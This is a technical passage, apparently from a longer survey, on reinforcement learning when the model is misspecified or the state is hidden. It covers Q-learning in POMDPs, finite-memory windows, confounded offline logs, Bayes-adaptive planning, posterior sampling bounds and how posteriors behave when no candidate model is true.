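In their proof, Kara and Yüksel set the learning rate $\alpha$ to roughly one over the number of times the pair has occurred, which makes each estimate a running average. Ergodicity makes the average rewards and the frequencies of next observations converge to $\bar r$ and $\bar P$. The only remaining error then comes from the estimated values of the next observations, and discounting shrinks that error by a factor of about $\gamma$ with each round of updates. None of these steps requires the observations to be Markov.

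For the device with $q=1/2$ and a discount of 0.99, the auxiliary MDP has one state, in which pushing gives a reward of 0.5. Q-learning converges to a value of 50 for pushing and 49.5 for waiting. Pushing forever is therefore optimal in the auxiliary MDP, but it yields almost no reward on the real device.

The loss is much smaller in an example that Kara and Yüksel simulated. A machine breaks down whenever a shock hits it. Each step with a broken machine costs 1.5, each attempted repair costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.7. The chance of a shock is 60% if there was one on the previous step and 10% otherwise, so shocks tend to come in runs. The agent sees whether the machine works but not the shocks, and it explores by attempting a repair with probability 1/2 at each step. A repair of a broken machine succeeds 53% of the time in the auxiliary MDP. In the real process, it succeeds 40% of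 the time just after a breakdown, when another shock is likely, and 58% of the time if the machine was already broken on the previous step.

A learner that uses only the machine's current condition repairs it whenever it is broken, at a total discounted cost of about 1.66. A learner that also uses the previous condition waits one step after a breakdown before repairing, at a cost of about 1.59. The second rule does better only because it postpones some of the cost, and later costs are discounted more. In the long run, both rules cost an average of 0.5 per step.

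The convergence theorem assumes a fixed exploration policy, but most agents explore around their current best guess. Kaelbling and colleagues note that Q-learning can then oscillate in some simple environments. A small change to the device shows how this can happen. Suppose waiting also gives a reward of 0.1, and the agent takes its preferred action on 95% of steps. While it prefers pushing, the device is charged only 5% of the time, so pushing appears to give an average reward of 0.05, less than waiting gives. Once it prefers waiting, pushing appears to give 0.95. If the agent re-estimates the rewards from fresh data after each change of preference, it will switch back and forth forever. Its average reward per step is about 0.05 while it prefers pushing and 0.14 while it prefers waiting, but alternating the two actions would give 0.55.

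Large problems have too many possible observations to list in a table, so learners often estimate values as weighted sums of features. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) shows that learning still converges when the task is only to estimate a fixed policy's value and the influence of the past fades quickly enough. The limit is the same as if the data had come from the auxiliary MDP. The average error of this limit, measured against the policy's value in that MDP, is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error that any weighted sum of the features could achieve. This bound does not include the gap between the auxiliary MDP and the real process, which Kara bounds only for POMDPs in which the agent uses a limited memory.

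Q-learning with features is not guaranteed to converge in general, but Kara describes three cases in which it does. It converges if the features can represent the rewards and transitions of the auxiliary MDP exactly, if they merely sort observations and actions into bins, or if the exploration policy stays close enough to the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. At a discount near 1, this last condition allows very little exploration. Convergence can fail because the weights fit the actions the agent takes often while exploring, but each update uses the value of the greedy action, which the agent may seldom have tried. This problem also arises in ordinary MDPs, so hidden state is not its cause.

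### Policies without memory

Singh and colleagues asked how much an agent can lose by acting only on its current observation. In their main example, two states look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves it in place. The action that gives $R$ in one state gives $-R$ in the other.

| Policy | Discounted return with $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ |
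|---|---|
| Optimal, if the agent could see the state | 100 |
| Alternating between the two actions | at least 98 |
| Choosing at random with equal probability | 0 |
| Always taking the same action | at most −98 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that failing to distinguish just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. This is because $R$ can be arbitrarily large, but the loss is also large relative to the possible range. The agent that always takes the same action loses at least 198 out of a range of 200. Acting at random recovers about half of that loss, and a rule with one bit of memory recovers nearly all of it.

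Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot trying to get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it is likely to end up in one of two stretches of hall that look the same but require opposite turns. If the robot has no memory and always makes the same choice in places that look the same, it sometimes gets stuck forever, so the average time to reach the printer is infinite. The best random rule without memory is to go east with probability $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.59, and west otherwise. Finding the best memoryless rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

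Hidden state can even make it unclear what "best" means. In an MDP, some policy is optimal from every state, but with hidden state there may be none. Suppose two starting points lead to two states that look the same. One action gives a reward of 100 in the first state and −100 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Making either action more likely helps from one starting point and hurts from the other. Singh and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward per step instead, which they show is equivalent to maximising the discounted values of the observations, each weighted by how often the policy visits it.

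These examples are deliberately extreme. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks. It also notes that Q-learning often performs poorly, but sarsa(λ), a related method that credits an action with rewards over many later steps, often performs very well. Q-learning uses only the next reward and the estimated value of the next observation, which is unreliable if several different states produce that observation.

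Suppose an agent using the device with the hidden charge pushes on 95% of steps and learns by adding up the actual rewards that follow each action. Rewards two or more steps later do not depend on the current action. Over the current step and the next, a push brings an average of 0.05 and a wait brings 0.94, so the agent credits waiting. This corrects the error in Q-learning, but without memory the agent still cannot average more than 1/4 per step.

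### How much memory is enough?

If the agent knows the model, it can use Bayes' rule to track the probability of each hidden state. This distribution, called the belief, is a posterior over states within one model, not over models. It contains everything in the history that is relevant to the decision, so a POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if the belief serves as the state. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and an agent with a misspecified model will generally compute the wrong one.

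A cruder approach treats the current observation, the previous $N$ observations and the last $N$ actions as the state. The agent can then run ordinary Q-learning without a model. This works to the extent that older history doesn't matter. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, make this condition precise using a property called filter stability.

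Imagine two observers who know the model. One has followed the whole history up to time $t$. The other knows nothing about it and starts from the long-run frequencies of the hidden states under the exploration policy. Both then watch the same $N$ steps. If their beliefs about the hidden state become nearly identical, the older history has stopped mattering and the window is long enough. Let $L_t$ be the expected difference that remains between their beliefs, under whichever policy makes it largest. (The difference is twice the total-variation distance, so it is at most 2.) The policy that Q-learning finds with this window then loses at most

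$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t$$

on average, compared with the best policy that uses the entire history. The device with the hidden charge is an ideal case. After any one action, both observers know whether it is charged, so a window of one step gives $L_t=0$ and no loss.

Observers' beliefs can merge for two main reasons. The hidden state may change so randomly that its distant past doesn't affect the present, or the observations may be so informative that any observer soon works out the state. Arguments based on informative observations usually show that the beliefs merge eventually, but not how fast. Under more explicit conditions, Kara and Yüksel prove that the error falls exponentially with the length of the window.

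Exponential decay can require a long memory. Suppose the difference starts at 2 and each extra step of memory halves it. With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, a window of 16 steps brings the bound below 1, which is 1% of the highest possible return. If each step removes 10% of the difference instead, the window must be 101 steps long. With just two possible observations and two actions, a 16-step window has about 8.6 billion possible contents, and the convergence theorem requires the agent to keep revisiting them all. A longer window reduces the error from hidden state but requires more data.

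A window of recent observations fails when something important happened long ago and left no trace in later observations. For example, a robot might read a sign, drive down a long, featureless corridor, and reach a junction where it must turn the way the sign indicated. A window that stops just short of the sign is no better for choosing the turn than no memory at all. One extra bit of memory would be enough if the robot had learned to store the sign's direction in it.

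Features can replace the table, but they make the error bound larger. For estimating the value of a fixed policy that uses a window, Kara's bound adds a second term to the filter-stability error. This term is the features' best possible error multiplied by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of features. With 100 features and a discount of 0.99, the factor is at least about 1,000.

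Alternatively, the agent can learn a compact summary of the history. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to compress the past into a summary that predicts the next observation, then apply Q-learning to the summary. Their theory assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the summary, the action and the next observation. If, for every history, the prediction from the summary is within a total-variation distance of $\varepsilon$ of the prediction from the full history, Q-learning's values are off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is the same factor as in the simulation lemma. Kara and Yüksel object that a condition on every history is too strict for most POMDPs, where filter stability controls the error only on average.

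Bounding the error in the values also does little to guarantee a good policy. In the device with $q=1/2$, a learner with no memory has $\varepsilon=0.5$ if it counts the payoff as part of the next observation. At a discount of 0.99, the bound is then 5,000, which is useless. The actual errors are at most 0.75. Pushing is worth 50.25 when the device is charged and 49.25 when it is not, while Q-learning estimates 50. Waiting is worth 49.75 in both cases, while Q-learning estimates 49.5. Yet the resulting policy earns almost nothing. A single bad choice loses little reward if the agent acts well afterwards, but this agent makes the same bad choice at every step.

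### Logged data with a hidden cause

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's decisions instead of collecting its own data. Hidden variables can do more damage in this setting, because the person who made the decisions may have seen something that the record leaves out.

Suppose a human operator can see a light that shows when the device is charged. The operator waits when the light is off and pushes when it is on, so every push in the log pays 1. The log contains the actions and payoffs but not the light. But a push at a random moment would pay 1/2 on average, since the device is charged half the time, and pushing forever would pay nothing.

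This is confounding, in which a hidden variable affects both the action and its outcome. (Singh and colleagues use the word differently, for two states that look the same.) An agent that chooses its actions using only $x$ and a random number avoids the problem, because the mix of hidden states behind $x$ is then the same for every action, so $\mu(s\mid x,a)$ does not depend on $a$. The agent's estimate of $1-q$ is correct for a single push at a random moment during exploration, but wrong for pushing all the time. In the operator's log, by contrast, the pushes all come from one hidden state and the waits from the other.

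A posterior cannot fix this, even if the true model is among the candidates. Given the operator's actions, a model with the hidden charge and a model in which every push gives a reward of 1 both predict the log perfectly. If the learner assumes nothing about why the operator chose those actions, the posterior odds between the two models equal the prior odds, however long the log is. An agent with access to the device could tell the models apart by pushing twice in a row, but the log contains no such case.

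Memory would prevent the worst mistake in this example. Every rewarded push in the log came after a wait, so a learner that conditions on the previous action and copies what it has seen will alternate and earn 1/2. This works only because the recorded history reveals the hidden variable, which it often doesn't in other problems.

For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% for them and from 90% to 95% for the rest. Doctors can see who is severely ill and give the drug to 90% of those patients, but to only 10% of the others. The records leave out severity and show that 54.5% of treated patients recovered, compared with 84% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to do serious harm. In fact, 72.5% of all patients would recover if everyone received it, and 60% if nobody did. More records of the same kind would only make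 the wrong conclusion look more certain. The hospital could correct the estimate by recording severity, or by assigning the drug at random to some patients.

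## How does an agent act on a posterior over models?

An agent that assumes one of its candidate models is true can treat that model's identity as a hidden state in a POMDP. This state stays fixed for the agent's lifetime, and the agent's belief about it is the posterior over models. Each transition the agent observes carries some information about which model is true.

### The belief as part of the state

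The enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its state consists of the physical state $s$ and the belief $b$, where $b(M_k)$ is the current probability of candidate $M_k$. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh) traces the idea to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959.

The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, averaged over the candidates with their prior probabilities $b_0$:

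$$J(\pi)=\sum_k b_0(M_k)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,M_k,\pi\right]$$

The policy may use the entire history, since the history determines the belief. If $P_k$ gives the transition probabilities in candidate $M_k$, the agent's overall prediction for the next state, and its new belief after seeing $s'$, are

$$P_b(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_k b(M_k)\,P_k(s'\mid s,a),\qquad b'(M_k)=\frac{b(M_k)\,P_k(s'\mid s,a)}{P_b(s'\mid s,a)}$$

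The second formula is Bayes' rule for a single step. With known rewards, the best achievable value then satisfies the following equation, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, set out:

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',b')\Big\}$$

This is the ordinary equation for optimal values in an MDP, except that the belief changes along with the state. The agent handles learning by planning in this larger but fully known problem. Because $b'$ appears on the right-hand side, an action's value includes the benefit of what the agent will learn from it. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* that the agent therefore doesn't have to decide separately how much to explore.

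In a small MDP, the belief can be a table of counts. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state and adds these to starting counts that represent the prior. For the chain task with a single unknown slip probability, the agent needs only two counts, one for slips and one for steps without a slip.

### Two doors

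Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a reward of 10 and the other to a loss of 10. It has two candidate models, one with the good door on the left and one with it on the right. The agent can also skip both doors and take a safe reward of 1, or give up 1 unit of reward to look behind the doors before choosing.

At even odds, opening a door is worth 0 on average and walking away is worth 1. Looking first is worth 9, because the agent loses 1 by looking and then gains 10 by opening the good door. If the agent believes the likelier door is good with probability $p$, opening it at once is worth $20p-10$, which exceeds 9 only when $p$ is above 95%.

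Each candidate model specifies which door is good, so the best policy under either one is to open that door without looking first. Looking helps only an agent that doesn't know which model is true, so methods that plan with one model at a time never look.

An agent can use its posterior in at least four ways. It can plan with the most likely model. It can plan with the averaged model $P_b$, holding the belief fixed while it plans. *EUBRL* (2025) calls this the mean MDP and describes it as a simple but effective alternative to full planning. The agent can draw one model at random from the posterior and act as if it were true, which is called posterior sampling. Or it can solve the full Bayes-adaptive problem. The table gives the expected reward from one visit to the doors.

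| Method | 50% sure of the left door | 80% sure | 97% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest model | 0 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Averaged model | 1 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Posterior sampling | 0 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| Bayes-adaptive planning | 9 | 9 | 9.4 |

The averaged model makes the agent cautious, since at even odds it takes the safe reward. But the agent still never looks, because with a fixed belief the doors are as uncertain after looking as before, so looking seems to waste 1 unit of reward.

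Averaging also distorts predictions over many steps. Suppose a machine either never breaks or breaks with probability 0.02 per step, and the agent considers these equally likely. In the averaged model it breaks with probability 0.01 per step, so it has a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps. The correct figure is 57%, because there is a 50% chance that the machine never breaks. More generally, Lin and colleagues point out that drawing a new model at every step is a different problem from drawing one and keeping it.

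The belief matters even more when information is unreliable. Suppose each look points to the right door only 85% of the time, with independent errors. Starting from even odds, the agent is 85% sure after one look, and opening the indicated door is worth 7, but looking again is better. The best plan is to keep looking until one door has been indicated two more times than the other, when the agent is 97% sure. This takes 2.7 looks on average and is worth about 6.7 in total, compared with 6 for looking once and then choosing.

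### Why exact planning is rarely possible

The door problem is easy to solve because the belief is one number. With ten candidate models and probabilities rounded to whole percentage points, there are about 4.3 trillion possible beliefs for each physical state. The standard planning method would have to compute a value for each one at every time step.

Fellows and colleagues list three difficulties. The agent has to maintain a posterior over transition probabilities, which is hard even with fairly few state variables. It also has to average predictions over that posterior and plan for every history it might encounter. There are exceptions, such as a set of slot machines with unrelated payouts and discounted rewards, where the agent can compute a score for each machine separately (the Gittins index) and play the machine with the highest score.

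Arumugam and Singh look for other problems that might be manageable. They define the information horizon as the number of steps after which the agent will have identified the true model, whatever it does. After that, its belief no longer changes, so ordinary planning is enough. They also propose grouping similar beliefs, which reduces the computation needed for planning but introduces some error. Their analysis explicitly assumes a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one.

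In practice, researchers approximate either the posterior or the planning. To approximate the posterior, they can train an ensemble of separate models and treat each as a draw from it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a version in which each model starts from its own random draw from the prior and trains on data with its own random noise added. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this produces exact draws from the posterior if the choice of actions does not depend on the data. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Small ensembles also make the agent greedier and more likely to settle on a poor action too early.

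Another approach is to train a policy with memory. The designer draws many environments from the prior, and a neural network acts in each for a whole lifetime, receiving its past observations as input. Training adjusts the network to increase its average return, which is the objective $J$ above. If training succeeds on the two doors, the network learns to look and then open the door it saw was good, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. *VariBASed* (2026) describes a related strategy of using large networks to approximate the belief, the dynamics and the policy, because tracking the exact belief is usually intractable too. The range of training environments serves as the prior, so an environment unlike any of them is outside the model class.

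Fellows and colleagues trained a network of this general kind on a search-and-rescue task, a larger problem similar to the two doors, and it learned to behave almost optimally. Two existing Bayesian methods failed, even when given idealised versions of what they would normally have to learn, because neither plans for how its beliefs will change.

### How posterior sampling works

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs by planning for one sampled model at a time. Strens proposed it for reinforcement learning in 2000, and *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gives the first proof of a regret bound for it. At the start of each fixed-length episode, the agent draws a model from the posterior and computes the optimal policy for that model. It follows this policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior on what it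 observed.

The agent thus follows each policy with a probability equal to its current belief that the policy is optimal. It keeps trying plausible policies and stops trying a policy once the data make it unlikely to be the best.

An agent explores more efficiently if it keeps the same sampled model for a whole episode. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* gives the example of a long row of states in which only one of the two ends has a reward, and the agent does not know which. An agent that starts in the middle and draws one model per episode walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is in the first episode. An agent that draws a new model at every step changes direction at random. If each end is 20 steps away and an episode lasts 20 steps, the second agent reaches an end about once in 524,000 episodes.

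Posterior sampling can still be very inefficient. An agent using it never looks before choosing between the two doors, but it learns which one is good by opening either. If the doors stay the same for many visits, this agent loses 10 on average on the first visit and nothing afterwards, whereas an agent that looks loses 1. With 1,000 doors, only one of them good, the posterior-sampling agent would open about 500 bad doors before finding the good one, while a single look would still identify it. The tutorial describes a similar "revealing action" that posterior sampling never chooses. It also warns against posterior sampling when time is short. A gambler with fewer plays than slot machines should settle for the best of the first few machines instead of continuing to try new ones.

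### What the guarantees assume

The proof by Osband and colleagues rests on one observation. Given everything the agent has seen, the true model $M^\star$ and the sampled model $M_k$ have the same probability distribution. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average. If $\pi_k$ is the policy for the sampled model, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\star}_{M^\star}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^\star}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^\star}\big]$$

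The left-hand side is the regret for the episode, which depends on an optimal policy that the agent does not know. The right-hand side is the error in the sampled model's estimate of the value of the policy the agent follows. As in the simulation lemma, that error comes from wrong predictions, but only in the states that the policy visits, and visiting those states gives the agent data that reduce the error.

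This argument depends on the true model being drawn at random from the prior. If the prior rules out the true model, the sampled and true models cannot have the same distribution, and the equation may not hold.

For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, Osband and colleagues showed that the expected regret grows no faster than about $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore falls towards zero. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the bound, again up to constants and logarithms, to

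$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2$$

With 100 states, the first term is ten times smaller than in the older bound. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than this term when transition probabilities can differ between steps of an episode. Earlier proofs of comparable rates needed restrictions on the prior, such as independent beliefs about different states. Goo and Hong allow any prior, including one in which an observation in one state changes the agent's beliefs about all the others.

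If we ignore constants and logarithms, the second term is the larger of the two for the first $S^3AH$ episodes, or about 5,000 for an environment the size of the chain task with 20-step episodes. The result also assumes that the agent can sample from the exact posterior and plan perfectly for each sampled model, so it does not cover ensembles.

Both bounds are for Bayesian regret, which averages over environments drawn from the agent's own prior. Belomestny and colleagues caution that regret may be much higher in particular hard environments. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) gives the extreme case of an agent that is certain of one model from the start. Its Bayesian regret is zero because the average covers only the environment it believes in, but it could be wrong forever.

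Some regret bounds hold for every MDP with finitely many states and actions. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) proves one of about $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ over $T$ steps, which is within a factor of $H$ of the best possible. Its agent keeps a normal distribution over the value of each action instead of a posterior over models, and this distribution is deliberately wide so that the agent keeps exploring. This class of MDPs is so broad that only hidden state can make it misspecified.

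*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) compares posterior sampling with the best possible learner that starts from the same prior, instead of using regret. It studies bandits, which are problems with a single state and repeated choices among actions, or arms. On average, posterior sampling chooses a suboptimal arm at most twice as often as any other policy.

This does not contradict the two-door example. Sellke and Valiant assume that the arms are independent, so trying one provides no information about the others, whereas opening one door reveals what is behind the other. They also count mistakes without weighing how bad each one is. Looking would count as one mistake, and so would opening the wrong door, although opening the wrong door is far worse.

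### A wrong prior that still includes the truth

An agent's prior is rarely exactly right. The learner in the chain task could correct even a very bad prior quickly, because every step provided relevant data whatever it did. An agent whose actions determine what data it gets can take much longer to correct a bad prior.

Liu and Li analyse a case with two models and two actions. One action gives a reward half the time under both models, so the agent learns nothing from taking it. The other gives a reward slightly more often than that under the true model and slightly less often under the false one. If the true model has prior probability $p$, an agent using posterior sampling initially takes the better action on only a fraction $p$ of rounds. At $p=0.01$, it initially gathers the evidence that would correct its prior at a hundredth of the rate it would if it took that action every round.

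They prove that the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is of the order of $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small. Reducing $p$ by a factor of a million can therefore multiply the regret by 1,000, if there are enough rounds for the agent to lose that much. When $p$ is close to one, the worst case is of the order of $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$, so a good prior helps. The upper bounds apply only to this small problem, but the lower bounds show that an agent with more candidate models can do just as badly.

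A prior can also be too vague. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) considers rewards that are a linear function of $d$ unknown numbers, with a bell-shaped prior on them. A wider prior adds regret during initial exploration, but once the agent has narrowed the possibilities, further regret depends on the noise in the rewards and hardly on the prior's width. A vague prior therefore usually does less harm than a misplaced, confident one. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) likewise warns that the main danger is giving the best action too low a probability of being best. *Priors Matter* (2025) notes that an agent explores too much if its posterior narrows too slowly and too little if it narrows too quickly.

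Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the cost of a wrong prior much more generally. Suppose that nature draws the environment from one prior and the agent uses another, and that the total-variation distance between the two is $\varepsilon$. Over $H$ rounds, posterior sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

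$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

less than posterior sampling with the right one, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions.

The proof compares two copies of the agent, one with each prior. After the same history, their action probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do. Averaged over histories, the distance between the posteriors is at most $2\varepsilon$ at any round. Over $H$ rounds, the chance that the two copies ever act differently is at most $2H\varepsilon$, and once they do, the loss is at most $HB$. The expected loss is therefore at most $2H^2\varepsilon B$, which is quadratic in the horizon, as in the simulation lemma.

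With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and average rewards between 0 and 1, the loss over ten rounds is at most 2. Over 50 rounds the bound reaches 50, the most the agent could earn, so the result is useful mainly for short tasks. The bound cannot be improved much, because with many more actions than rounds and a very small $\varepsilon$, some pairs of priors cause a loss of about $H^2\varepsilon/2$. Nearly the same upper bound holds for POMDPs, which include problems where actions have lasting consequences.

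Such worst cases may be uncommon. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* reports a simulation in which the agent recommended 100 of 1,000 items at a time. Posterior sampling had a total regret of about 82 with a uniform prior that did not match how the simulation generated the items, not much worse than with a suitable prior. With the same uniform prior, a method that favours actions whose reward could plausibly be high had a regret of about 102, even after the experimenters tuned it for the task.

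An agent that faces many similar tasks can also learn its prior from them. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on simulated ten-round tasks with six arms in two groups of three, where the rewards within each group were strongly correlated. An agent that learned both the average rewards and the correlations from 5,000 earlier tasks performed almost as well as one given the correct prior. An agent that learned only the averages levelled off at much lower performance because it treated the arms as unrelated.

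The bound by Simchowitz and colleagues even allows the agent's prior to leave out some environments, provided that nature rarely draws them, because the bound averages over nature's draws and gives rare failures little weight. If the agent instead spends its whole life in one fixed environment, nature's prior puts all its probability on that environment. If the agent's prior gives it probability $p$, the distance between the priors is $1-p$. If the agent's prior leaves it out, the distance is 1 and the bound is $2H^2B$, at least twice the most the agent could lose. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that the behavior of posterior sampling with misspecified models is still poorly understood.

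## Where does the posterior go when no candidate model is true?

The log-odds of a true model against its rivals rise steadily as data accumulate, and a similar rule holds when every candidate is wrong. This rule is easiest to derive for data that do not depend on the agent's choices, as when a learner watches a machine that someone else operates.

### Certain without being right

Suppose the observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are independent draws from the true distribution $P^\star$, and the candidates $M_1$ and $M_2$ give each observation the probabilities $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(x)$. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

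$$\log\frac{p(M_1\mid D)}{p(M_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_1(x_i)}{P_2(x_i)}$$

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the sum gains a term with every observation. By the law of large numbers, the sum is roughly $n$ times its average term, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^\star}\!\left[\log\frac{P_1(x)}{P_2(x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\|P_2)-\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\|P_1)$$

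If $M_1$ has the smaller divergence from the truth, the odds in its favour grow exponentially, even if both models are poor. So in a finite list with a single best-fit model, that model's posterior probability approaches 1.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a fixed set of parameter values. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several values if the model is wrong, in which case the posterior need not settle on any one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. They showed that the posterior still concentrates near the models with the smallest KL divergence, at a rate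 that depends on how rich the model class is and how much prior weight lies near the best fit.

The altered chain shows that the posterior can become this certain even when no candidate model is true. Suppose the data cover the chain's five states equally. After 1,000 steps, the log-odds of a slip probability of 0.2 against 0.3 average 25.7, which corresponds to odds of about 150 billion to one. The average is the same in the original chain, where the true slip probability is 0.2. After 10,000 steps, the posterior puts about 99% of its weight between 0.19 and 0.21, although no state in the altered chain has a slip probability in that range.

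### Two wrong coins

Now suppose that two candidates are equally wrong. A coin is fair, but the learner considers only two models, in which heads has probability 0.4 or 0.6. With equal priors, the odds depend only on how far heads lead tails:

$$\frac{p(0.6\mid D)}{p(0.4\mid D)}=1.5^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

Both models have at least 5% of the posterior only while the numbers of heads and tails differ by 7 or less. After 10,000 flips the difference has a standard deviation of 100, so there is about a 94% chance that one model has more than 95% of the posterior. Which model that is depends purely on chance. A lead of 100 heads, which is unremarkable for a fair coin, gives odds of about 400 quadrillion to one.

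More data makes this worse. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated the chance that one of the two models has more than 99% of the posterior. It is 73% after 1,000 flips, 91% after 10,000 and over 99% after a million. The favored model also changes, because the posterior returns to even odds whenever heads and tails are level, which happens about 79 times on average in 10,000 flips. If the flips continue forever, the posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other.

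This can cost an agent money. Suppose it can bet on either side of each flip, winning 0.8 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Before seeing any data, the agent averages its two models, predicts heads with probability 0.5 (which is correct) and declines to bet. After 10,000 flips it will probably be sure of one model and bet on the side that model favours. It then expects to gain 0.08 per flip but loses 0.1 on average.

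If one candidate is slightly less wrong, the posterior eventually settles on it, but this can take a lot of data. Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 model with a 0.42 model. After 1,000 flips, the worse model, 0.6, still had more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of datasets. Had one of the two candidates been true, the false one could have reached that level in at most about 1% of datasets. Here the worse model's chance of reaching it exceeds 1% for any number of flips from 36 to 11,611. This problem arises only when the models err in opposite directions. Between 0.4 and 0.42, which both understate the chance of heads, the posterior easily settles on the better model.

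Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods for inferring evolutionary trees from DNA can give conflicting trees near-certain support when different models are applied to the same data. The posterior probability of a tree or branch is so often 100% that researchers commonly report only lower values. In one simulation, sequences of 10,000 positions came from a known tree, and the analysis wrongly assumed that every position evolves at the same rate. The analysis accepted a false tree at the 99% level in 16.6% of datasets.

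Adding a fair coin to the candidates solves the coin problem, but users cannot always identify the missing model, so the failure cannot always be blamed on their leaving it out. Yang and Zhu note that the corresponding fix in the tree problem adds trees that may be biologically implausible and makes the posterior extremely sensitive to the prior.

### The penalty for complexity

Most candidate models have parameters of their own. Bayes' rule then uses the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the model's prior for its parameters:

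$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

This average penalises complexity. Suppose a coin is fair in one model, while in another its probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. If 50 of 100 flips are heads, the data favour the fair-coin model by 8 to 1. The flexible model can fit just as well, but its prior also covers many values that fit badly. With 60 heads the two models are about even, and with 70 the data favour the flexible model by more than 400 to 1.

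The marginal likelihood can also be read as a forecasting score, the product of the probabilities a model gives each observation after learning only from the earlier ones. A complex model does worse at first because it has more parameters to learn. For many standard models, the log-likelihood penalty for $k$ parameters is about $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$, so each extra parameter divides a model's odds by about 10 at 100 observations and by about 100 at 10,000.

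A better fit, by contrast, gains log-likelihood in proportion to $n$, so it eventually outweighs any fixed number of extra parameters. If two models fit equally well, the smaller one wins. Suppose the learner in the altered chain also considers a model with a separate slip probability for each state. That model gains 0.106 per step and overtakes the model with a single slip probability in fewer than 100 evenly spread steps on average. The learner is right to prefer the larger model here. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* similarly takes the steady gains from training larger models on more data as a sign that real data are more complex than the models people fit to them.

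But the priors on the parameters can distort the penalty even when the true model is one of the candidates. Yao and colleagues simulated a regression with 15 relevant variables, in which the candidates used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15. With enough data, most methods they tried found the full model, but Bayesian model averaging failed to because of the priors on the coefficients.

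Weighting each model's predictions by its posterior probability hedges less as data accumulate, because one weight approaches 1 and the average approaches that model's prediction. In a second simulation by Yao and colleagues, each candidate used only one of the 15 variables, so all were wrong. Averaging predicted better than picking a single model when data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as data accumulated.

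The posterior can also concentrate on one candidate almost immediately. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models for each of three tasks, predicting a US county's losses from hurricanes, floods or wildfires. After only 20 data points, a single candidate had at least 99.8% of the weight in every task.

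### A posterior that prefers models that are too large

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which the penalty for complexity fails. The task is to predict a number $Y$ from up to 50 variables, when in truth

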